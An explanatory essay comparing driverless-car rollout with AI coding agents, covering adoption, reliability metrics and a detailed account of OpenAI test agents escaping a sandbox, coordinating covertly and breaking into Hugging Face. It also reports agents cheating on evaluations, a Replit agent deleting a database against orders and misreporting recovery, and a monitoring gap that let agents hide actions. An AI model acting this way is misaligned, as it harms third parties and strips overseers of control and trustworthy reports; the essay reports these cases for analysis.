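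A robotaxi company has to buy cars before it can start service in a city. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a German business magazine that a car with all of Waymo's sensors and computers cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sells for more than $100,000. At $100,000 each, Waymo's 4,488 cars would have cost about $450 million. A robotaxi company also needs depots with enough chargers for the local fleet, and staff to clean, repair and retrieve the cars.

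Newer designs are cheaper. Baidu said in 2024 that its latest robotaxi, the RT6, cost less than $30,000, and Tesla is asking about the same for the Cybercab. But even with cheaper cars, a service needs more of them to provide more rides. Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars when it reached 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 24 rides per car per day. To provide another 500,000 at that rate, it would need another 3,000 cars in the cities where the new riders live.

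Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone that May. Users install it on computers they already have and give it access to their existing code, so Anthropic doesn't need a depot or local staff when someone signs up in a new country. It does need computing capacity, because the model runs on specialised chips in data centres. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that one software company's monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

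OpenAI's own researchers use far more. In October 2026 the median researcher's agent use would have cost about $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, and that of the heaviest-using tenth about $23,000, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over 250 working days, the median researcher's use would come to $600,000, though the computing costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

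Agents therefore depend on physical equipment too. But one data centre can serve a programmer in Lagos in the morning and another in California that evening, whereas a car in Phoenix can't help meet rush-hour demand in San Diego. The figures below come from the companies' own announcements. The revenue rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Waymo: paid rides per week | Claude Code: annual revenue rate |
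|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 50,000 | Not yet released |
| February 2025 | About 200,000 | Preview released |
| Summer 2025 | Over 250,000 (April) | Over $500 million (August) |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over $2.5 billion |

Waymo doubled its rides in the year to February 2026, which is fast for a transport business. If an average ride costs $20, its 400,000 rides a week would bring in about $420 million a year. Claude Code reached about six times that revenue within a year of its preview.

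Public software projects also show how widely people use agents. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, in the summer of 2026 Claude Code was submitting about 71,000 pull requests (proposed code changes for others to check and merge) to public projects each weekday, and OpenAI's Codex about 23,000. Amplifying is a little-known site, and its counts are hard to verify. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that GitHub, the main site where developers store code, holds about 872,000 files of instructions written for Claude Code, but such a file takes seconds to create and may belong to a project that nobody uses.

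### From code written to software shipped

The highest figures for use come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Its staff get the newest models early, and the company benefits when other firms copy its staff. The figure also covers only code, which is one part of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, and that staff told it research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

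Outside estimates are lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions American developers published on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. This figure is a minimum, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. Public projects may also differ from the private code Anthropic counted.

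Coding agents have spread furthest in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found them in almost all the projects in its sample, many of which were built nearly entirely by agents.

Adoption is slower among businesses in general. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). By the end of that period, Claude Code had been available to anyone for more than a year. The question covers AI of every kind, so the share using agents must be smaller.

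Installing an agent also doesn't immediately make a company more productive. The software company that He and colleagues studied was a favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

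The announcement itself changed little. A typical developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using an AI tool, and then kept growing. The share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Karpathy, who had been sceptical of coding agents, changed his view soon afterwards.

AI may not account for the whole doubling. When He and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain fell to 1.46 times, their main estimate. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but the developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't settle the question. The gain was about 12% in code repositories created before 2022, which could also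 be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer ones.

Unlike a paid robotaxi ride, a pull request may never reach a customer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved changes), but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

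Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work still needed to review and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of 1 or less means that neither can fully replace the other, and at 0.25, more of one helps very little without more of the other.

Suppose a release depends equally on code from AI and review by people. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the amount of code and H the amount of review, both starting at 1. With review held fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the first term falls to zero and leaves (½)^(−1/3), or 1.26. The paper's model has several successive stages, and agents can help at more than one, but the same limit applies at each stage where people remain necessary.

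Even the extra releases may have few users. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Many of the apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which agents may also have increased.

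### Twenty steps in a row

Reliability limits how much work people can hand over to agents, and long tasks seem to require a lot of it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. Alenezi (2026) points out in *From Determinism to Delegation* that an agent with a 95% success rate per step would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.95% of steps right, which means one mistake in 2,000 steps instead of one in 20.

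The formula assumes that the agent never notices a mistake, but a coding agent often does, because it can run the program and read the error message. Suppose a test after each step catches 90% of mistakes, and the agent retries until the test passes, with the same 95% chance of success each time. Only one attempt in 200 then produces a mistake that the test misses, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 90%. If the test catches 99% of mistakes, the chance rises to 99%, about what a model that made a hundred times fewer mistakes would achieve without tests.

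An agent that misunderstands the assignment may write code and tests that share the misunderstanding, and then retrying won't help. Retrying also works only if the mistake can be undone.

Correlated errors usually make an agent more likely to complete a task than the formula predicts, although Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because errors are often correlated and one error can cause others. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. It gets 95% of steps right on average and completes 95% of its tasks, far more than the 36% the formula predicts. The formula can still be too optimistic if steps get harder as a task goes on, for instance because the agent has more to keep track of.

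### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how well agents handle longer tasks uses the time people need for a task rather than the number of steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly programming, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance falls to one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

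METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and they have since grown faster. METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, according to Wikipedia's table of METR's results. The next month, METR changed its modelling, which cut its estimates of recent 50% horizons by up to a fifth.

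If agents had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be roughly 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times the measured figure. The gap suggests that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for agents, which fail at some short tasks and complete some much longer ones.

Extending the February curve gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90% success and about nine seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable because a few faulty tasks could change it completely. Headlines about time horizons usually use the 50% figure. A taxi that completed half its rides would be useless, but developers can use an agent that completes half its tasks if they can easily tell which half.

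METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Some models also pass the tests without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had run with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

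The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from three minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases were tenfold. Some of the earlier doublings represent less progress than some of the recent ones.

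The measured horizons also overstate how much ordinary work agents can do unaided. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. By the usual definition, their 50% horizon on real work was about two hours, far short of METR's 16 hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that required writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may change which tasks they assign as the agents improve, so the trend doesn't measure only the models' improvement.

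Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew stronger conclusions from the two companies' internal data. He put the 80%-success horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and estimated that the benchmarks imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the code well might finish the same task up to ten times faster. He also compared the companies' data with a projection from another index, not with METR measurements of the same models. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

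METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task can be checked automatically, so an agent can't find its mistakes by running a program, and developers can't easily train it on the results.

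### Running the same task five times

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will do the same thing when given the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

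They scored the results on twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always completes or always fails scores 1, because the user knows what to expect. A task it completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

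Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Most agents performed well when a tool failed, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models estimated their chance of success better on average, but on the general tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

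These results are weaker evidence about coding agents than about customer service. Neither set of tasks focuses on programming, and the study ran the models in only one setup per set. The overall score is also lower when an agent reaches the right answer by a different sequence of actions each time, which matters to an auditor but often not to a user. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

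Newer models still vary from one attempt to the next. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, added to ChatGPT Work in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in one financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave Astra and five other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

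Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for the person. As with driver assistance, the benefit depends on whether the person actually checks the work.

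At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses faults that nobody had yet found. In popular public projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share of unread changes is probably lower.

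## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: software errors that are hard to undo

When nobody reads an agent's changes, the harm from a bad one depends largely on how hard it is to undo. Some agent errors take a developer a few minutes to fix. Others have destroyed data, and in July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and copied private files.

### What undoing an error costs

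Bad code changes are usually the easiest to undo. Developers keep their code in a version-control system, which stores earlier versions of every file, so they can restore yesterday's version in minutes. Proposed changes, called pull requests, also don't affect the product until someone merges them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its agents got into the private source code of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, and opened a draft pull request there. The draft ended "without a merge, release, or production deployment". But opening it had already made Hugging Face's automated checks run some of the agents' code, which deleting the draft wouldn't undo.

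Withdrawing a software update doesn't reverse what it did while it was live. If a faulty update charges 500 customers twice, a developer can withdraw it in minutes, but the company still has to refund them.

Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy exists. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Lemkin recovered the records with Replit's restore function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

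The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it moved replaced the one before, so only the last survived. Gupta was only experimenting, but the same error would be serious for a firm with no backup. Even a nightly backup can be a day out of date, which is a much bigger problem for a bank than for a blog.

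Nobody can reliably recall information once someone else has it. In October 2026 an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anthropic could tell the police that the tip was false, but it couldn't undo anything they had done before a correction arrived. A leaked password is easier to deal with than a leaked document, because the owner can change the password.

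### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It ran the agents in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. It also ran them without the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

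Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and when an agent couldn't complete its task, it often looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a place to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which is no more than about 3.5% of the total if "tens of thousands" means at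 least 20,000.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the test required. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got them, and they spent days looking for a way around this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed without touching Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The second explanation has better support because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from its own logs. However, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools to review the records, and described those tools as "often-unreliable".

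Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from one server to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop this, according to its own report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal service by overloading it, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff blocked the route the agents had used, reported the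 flaw to the service's supplier and restarted the security tests on 7 July. Agents found another route within two days. Like Waymo's June update for construction zones, the repair addressed the failure that had already happened.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later an alarm about agents in OpenAI's systems led its staff to files that contained Hugging Face passwords. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those passwords, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers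 to work out what its agents had done.

### What the two companies could repair

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. This check mattered most because developers elsewhere download those files, and any tampering would have spread to their own systems.

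Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find out what had happened. Commercial AI models were no help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran a freely downloadable Chinese model on the company's own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the logs to another company.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a Helsinki conference in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The company has identified five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Wolf's claim is plausible if "critical" refers to customers' data, but the agents copied private source code and posted some private data on public pages. Deleting those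 pages doesn't remove any copies that strangers had already downloaded. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, whereas a criminal with the same access could have sold the passwords before Hugging Face replaced them.

OpenAI's own systems were hard to clean. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found secret keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected machines. An intrusion is harder to undo than a file deletion because staff must find everything the intruder left, and one missed key can let another intruder in.

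### What the incident slowed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it disclosed a wider slowdown, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked to the escape. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began selling GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers.

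On 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company resumed training on 1 October, at most 11 days later, after tightening security and barring the models from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

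Customers lost more time to the shelved release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back in late September because, it said, the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting to users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. They could keep using the previous version in the meantime.

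At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The companies chose all of these measures themselves. Government action has been slower, and some of it had other causes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). The break-in probably gave the agency more to ask about, though. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget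 reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public.

California sued separately on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and not every loss of control was a successful attack. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, though one incident can affect several organisations. California wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000. An injunction could cost OpenAI far more if it required changes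 to how the company tests its models.

The White House chose a voluntary approach that gives the government no power to stop a release. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls it a light regulatory approach. On 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines of 31 December for the companies to hire an auditor and the end of January for them to have minimum controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

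| Response | Voluntary? | How long | Products already on sale | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the research model | Yes | Since 25 July; no end date given | Not affected; the model was never on sale | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Yes | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | No sign of any effect | Heath, OpenAI |
| Anthropic's halted tests and paused training | Yes | Several weeks | No sign of any effect | Anthropic |
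| OpenAI's second training pause | Yes | 11 days at most, to 1 October | No sign of any effect | KQED, The Straits Times |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Yes | Replacement released on 17 November | Stayed on sale; upgrade came later | Bloomberg |
| FTC inquiry | No | Since the summer; still open at last report | No sign of any effect | CBS News |
| California's lawsuit | No | Since 16 November | None so far | International Business Times UK |
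| White House accord | Yes | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None so far | CNA |

The incidents delayed new models by weeks, but existing customers seem to have lost nothing. Cruise lost its Californian service within weeks of its crash because the state could suspend its permit, whereas OpenAI needs no such permit.

OpenAI can also argue that its products are safer than the agents it was testing. When it repeated the hacking tests in preliminary experiments with its coding product's instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and there is some evidence against relying on its safeguards. In October METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.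 OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

### One fault in thousands of copies

People who expect software agents to spread faster than driverless cars often argue that software errors do little damage. That is true when an error stays inside a system whose owner keeps earlier versions and notices the problem soon. The argument is weaker when many copies of an agent share a fault, because a failure too rare for one user to notice can be common across all the copies, as it can across a robotaxi fleet.

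OpenAI's products have this problem. If 2% of runs on impossible hacking tasks ended in an attack on somebody else's systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 200 attacks per million runs. Customers rarely set such tasks, so the rate in actual use is probably much lower, but OpenAI has far more customers than test runs.

That arithmetic assumes agents don't help one another, but in July they did. On 10 July one agent found 14 exposed passwords belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them where the others could read them. Agents that would never have found a password on their own could then use one. Waymo's cars can also repeat one another's mistakes, but one car entering a closed lane didn't make it easier for the next to do so.

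The better argument for software is that fixes can spread as fast as errors. Waymo took two weeks in June to update 3,871 cars. A company that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every customer with one change. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym across its systems on 20 July, the day it connected the agents with Hugging Face. Finding every copy of the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

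A fast fix helps only after somebody notices the fault. In July, OpenAI took nine days to notice, and by then the agents had finished their intrusion into Hugging Face. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, it detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people intervened. The response was much faster than in July, but the July agents took only 13 hours to gain control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

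Some damaged copies can't download the fix. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI later hired to check its findings about Hugging Face, sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many couldn't start up to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for five days. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that updates other people's software could cause a similar failure.

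A fix also spreads slowly when no single company controls all the copies. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much of the software that runs websites. Brotli's developers had corrected the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version at the time, so websites kept running the old one for months.

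Companies can limit the damage by sending a change to a few users first, much as Waymo opens a city to invited riders before everyone else. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after its failure. It works well for common faults, since an update that crashes every computer will also crash the first hundred. It works much less well for rare ones, because a small trial, like a short road test, will probably miss them, and the company would then release the faulty agent to everyone.

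## The argument over whether driving is a good guide to software agents

The simplest argument from cars to AI in general is that driving is an easy test of general intelligence, since most adults learn to do it. Rodney Brooks made this argument in his 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any mental work a person can, so it should be able to drive. Brooks reasoned that if driverless cars are late, AGI must be later still.

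The reasoning holds if AGI means matching people at everything, but it implies little about software agents, because a program can write excellent code without being able to drive. Machines also don't acquire skills in order of how easy people find them. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, whereas no car can yet drive everywhere an ordinary 18-year-old can. Comparisons with driving are more useful for understanding how systems become reliable and what slows their spread.

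### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used driving as a case study for AGI in a January 2024 blog post and developed the comparison in his October 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until six years later. Karpathy now says he is "very unimpressed by demos". He argues that in some kinds of work a demonstration is easy but a product is very hard, especially where failures have serious consequences.

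He explains the gap as a march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. A second nine brings it to 99% and a third to 99.9%, and each nine takes the same amount of work. He said his team got through two or three in about five years at Tesla.

Suppose a demonstration car gets through 90% of its miles without a mistake that would cause a police-recorded crash. To match human drivers, it has to go from one such mistake every 10 miles to one every 500,000. That is a 50,000-fold improvement, or 4.7 nines, which would take roughly eight to twelve years at Tesla's pace. If the car instead gets through 90% of its ten-mile trips without such a mistake, it needs only 3.7 more nines, which would take roughly six to nine years. A count of nines therefore means little without specifying what has to succeed, such as a mile, a trip or a finished program.

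The rule is also less pessimistic than it sounds. If each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work, failures fall exponentially as work accumulates, and a team with more money or better tools reaches each nine sooner. METR first found that its time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 23 months, about as long as a nine took at Tesla. The comparison is loose, because an agent that can finish longer tasks half the time isn't necessarily more dependable on short ones.

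Karpathy offers his rule from experience, without measurements, and the power law that Waymo's researchers found is less encouraging.

### Patel's objections and Karpathy's replies

Patel suggested several reasons why software agents might not take as long as self-driving cars. The first was that mistakes do more harm in driving. He said that a person makes a driving mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake.

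Karpathy replied that serious software has the same problem. He said a fault in a program that customers rely on can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people, so the possible harm is "almost unbounded". He made an exception for vibe coding, his term for letting an AI write software without reading the code, which suits small personal projects. He also thought software was in some ways harder than driving, because driving is one task among thousands and programming covers a much wider range.

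Patel then strengthened Karpathy's case by pointing out that agents could write seven years' worth of code in far less time. An agent that works 50 times as fast as a person, for example, would take about seven weeks, so a fault that a careful programmer makes once in seven years could appear about seven times a year.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Karpathy's view of the worst case. But the harm a fault can do varies much more in software than on the road. Nearly every robotaxi trip puts somebody at risk, whereas a company can start by using agents for internal reports and leave its payment system until last. Patel's objection therefore applies to a great deal of software, but not to the most important systems.

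Patel next objected that driving teams spent much of their time building abilities that agents now start with. A car had to recognise objects reliably and handle scenes slightly different from those in its training, such as a person waving traffic down the road. General AI models already have some of that common sense. He suggested that moving an agent into a new field would therefore be like taking a modern robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

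Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed. He accepted that general models adapt better than special-purpose ones, but said they still had many gaps and didn't provide "magical generalization completely out of the box". Waymo's experience supports him. The company trained part of its software with Gemini, a general model, and its cars still drove into construction zones. OpenAI's agents have also been uneven, doing far better at some of the company's own research tasks than at others.

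Patel also argued that speed matters more in driving than in most office work. A larger model generally takes longer to respond, because a model uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, each time. A car has to respond in a fraction of a second on the computer it carries, so its model has to be small. Patel guessed at tens of millions of parameters, though he said he didn't know. Most office work can wait for a larger model. Karpathy thought this was "roughly right", but added that doing office work for very large numbers of people would take so much computing that speed would matter there too.

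The extra time probably helps agents more by letting them test their work and retry than by allowing larger models.

Patel's last objection was economic. Running one more session of an existing model costs little, and the developer can spread the cost of training over every user, but adding a robotaxi means building another car. Karpathy agreed almost entirely. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said, and he expected industry to adapt much faster as a result. Claude Code's revenue passed Waymo's within about a year of the product's preview.

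He then asked what the software equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Two candidates are insurers' exclusion of AI from business policies and the union contract that Politico violated. Both make agents more expensive to use, but each contract or policy covers only the people who signed it.

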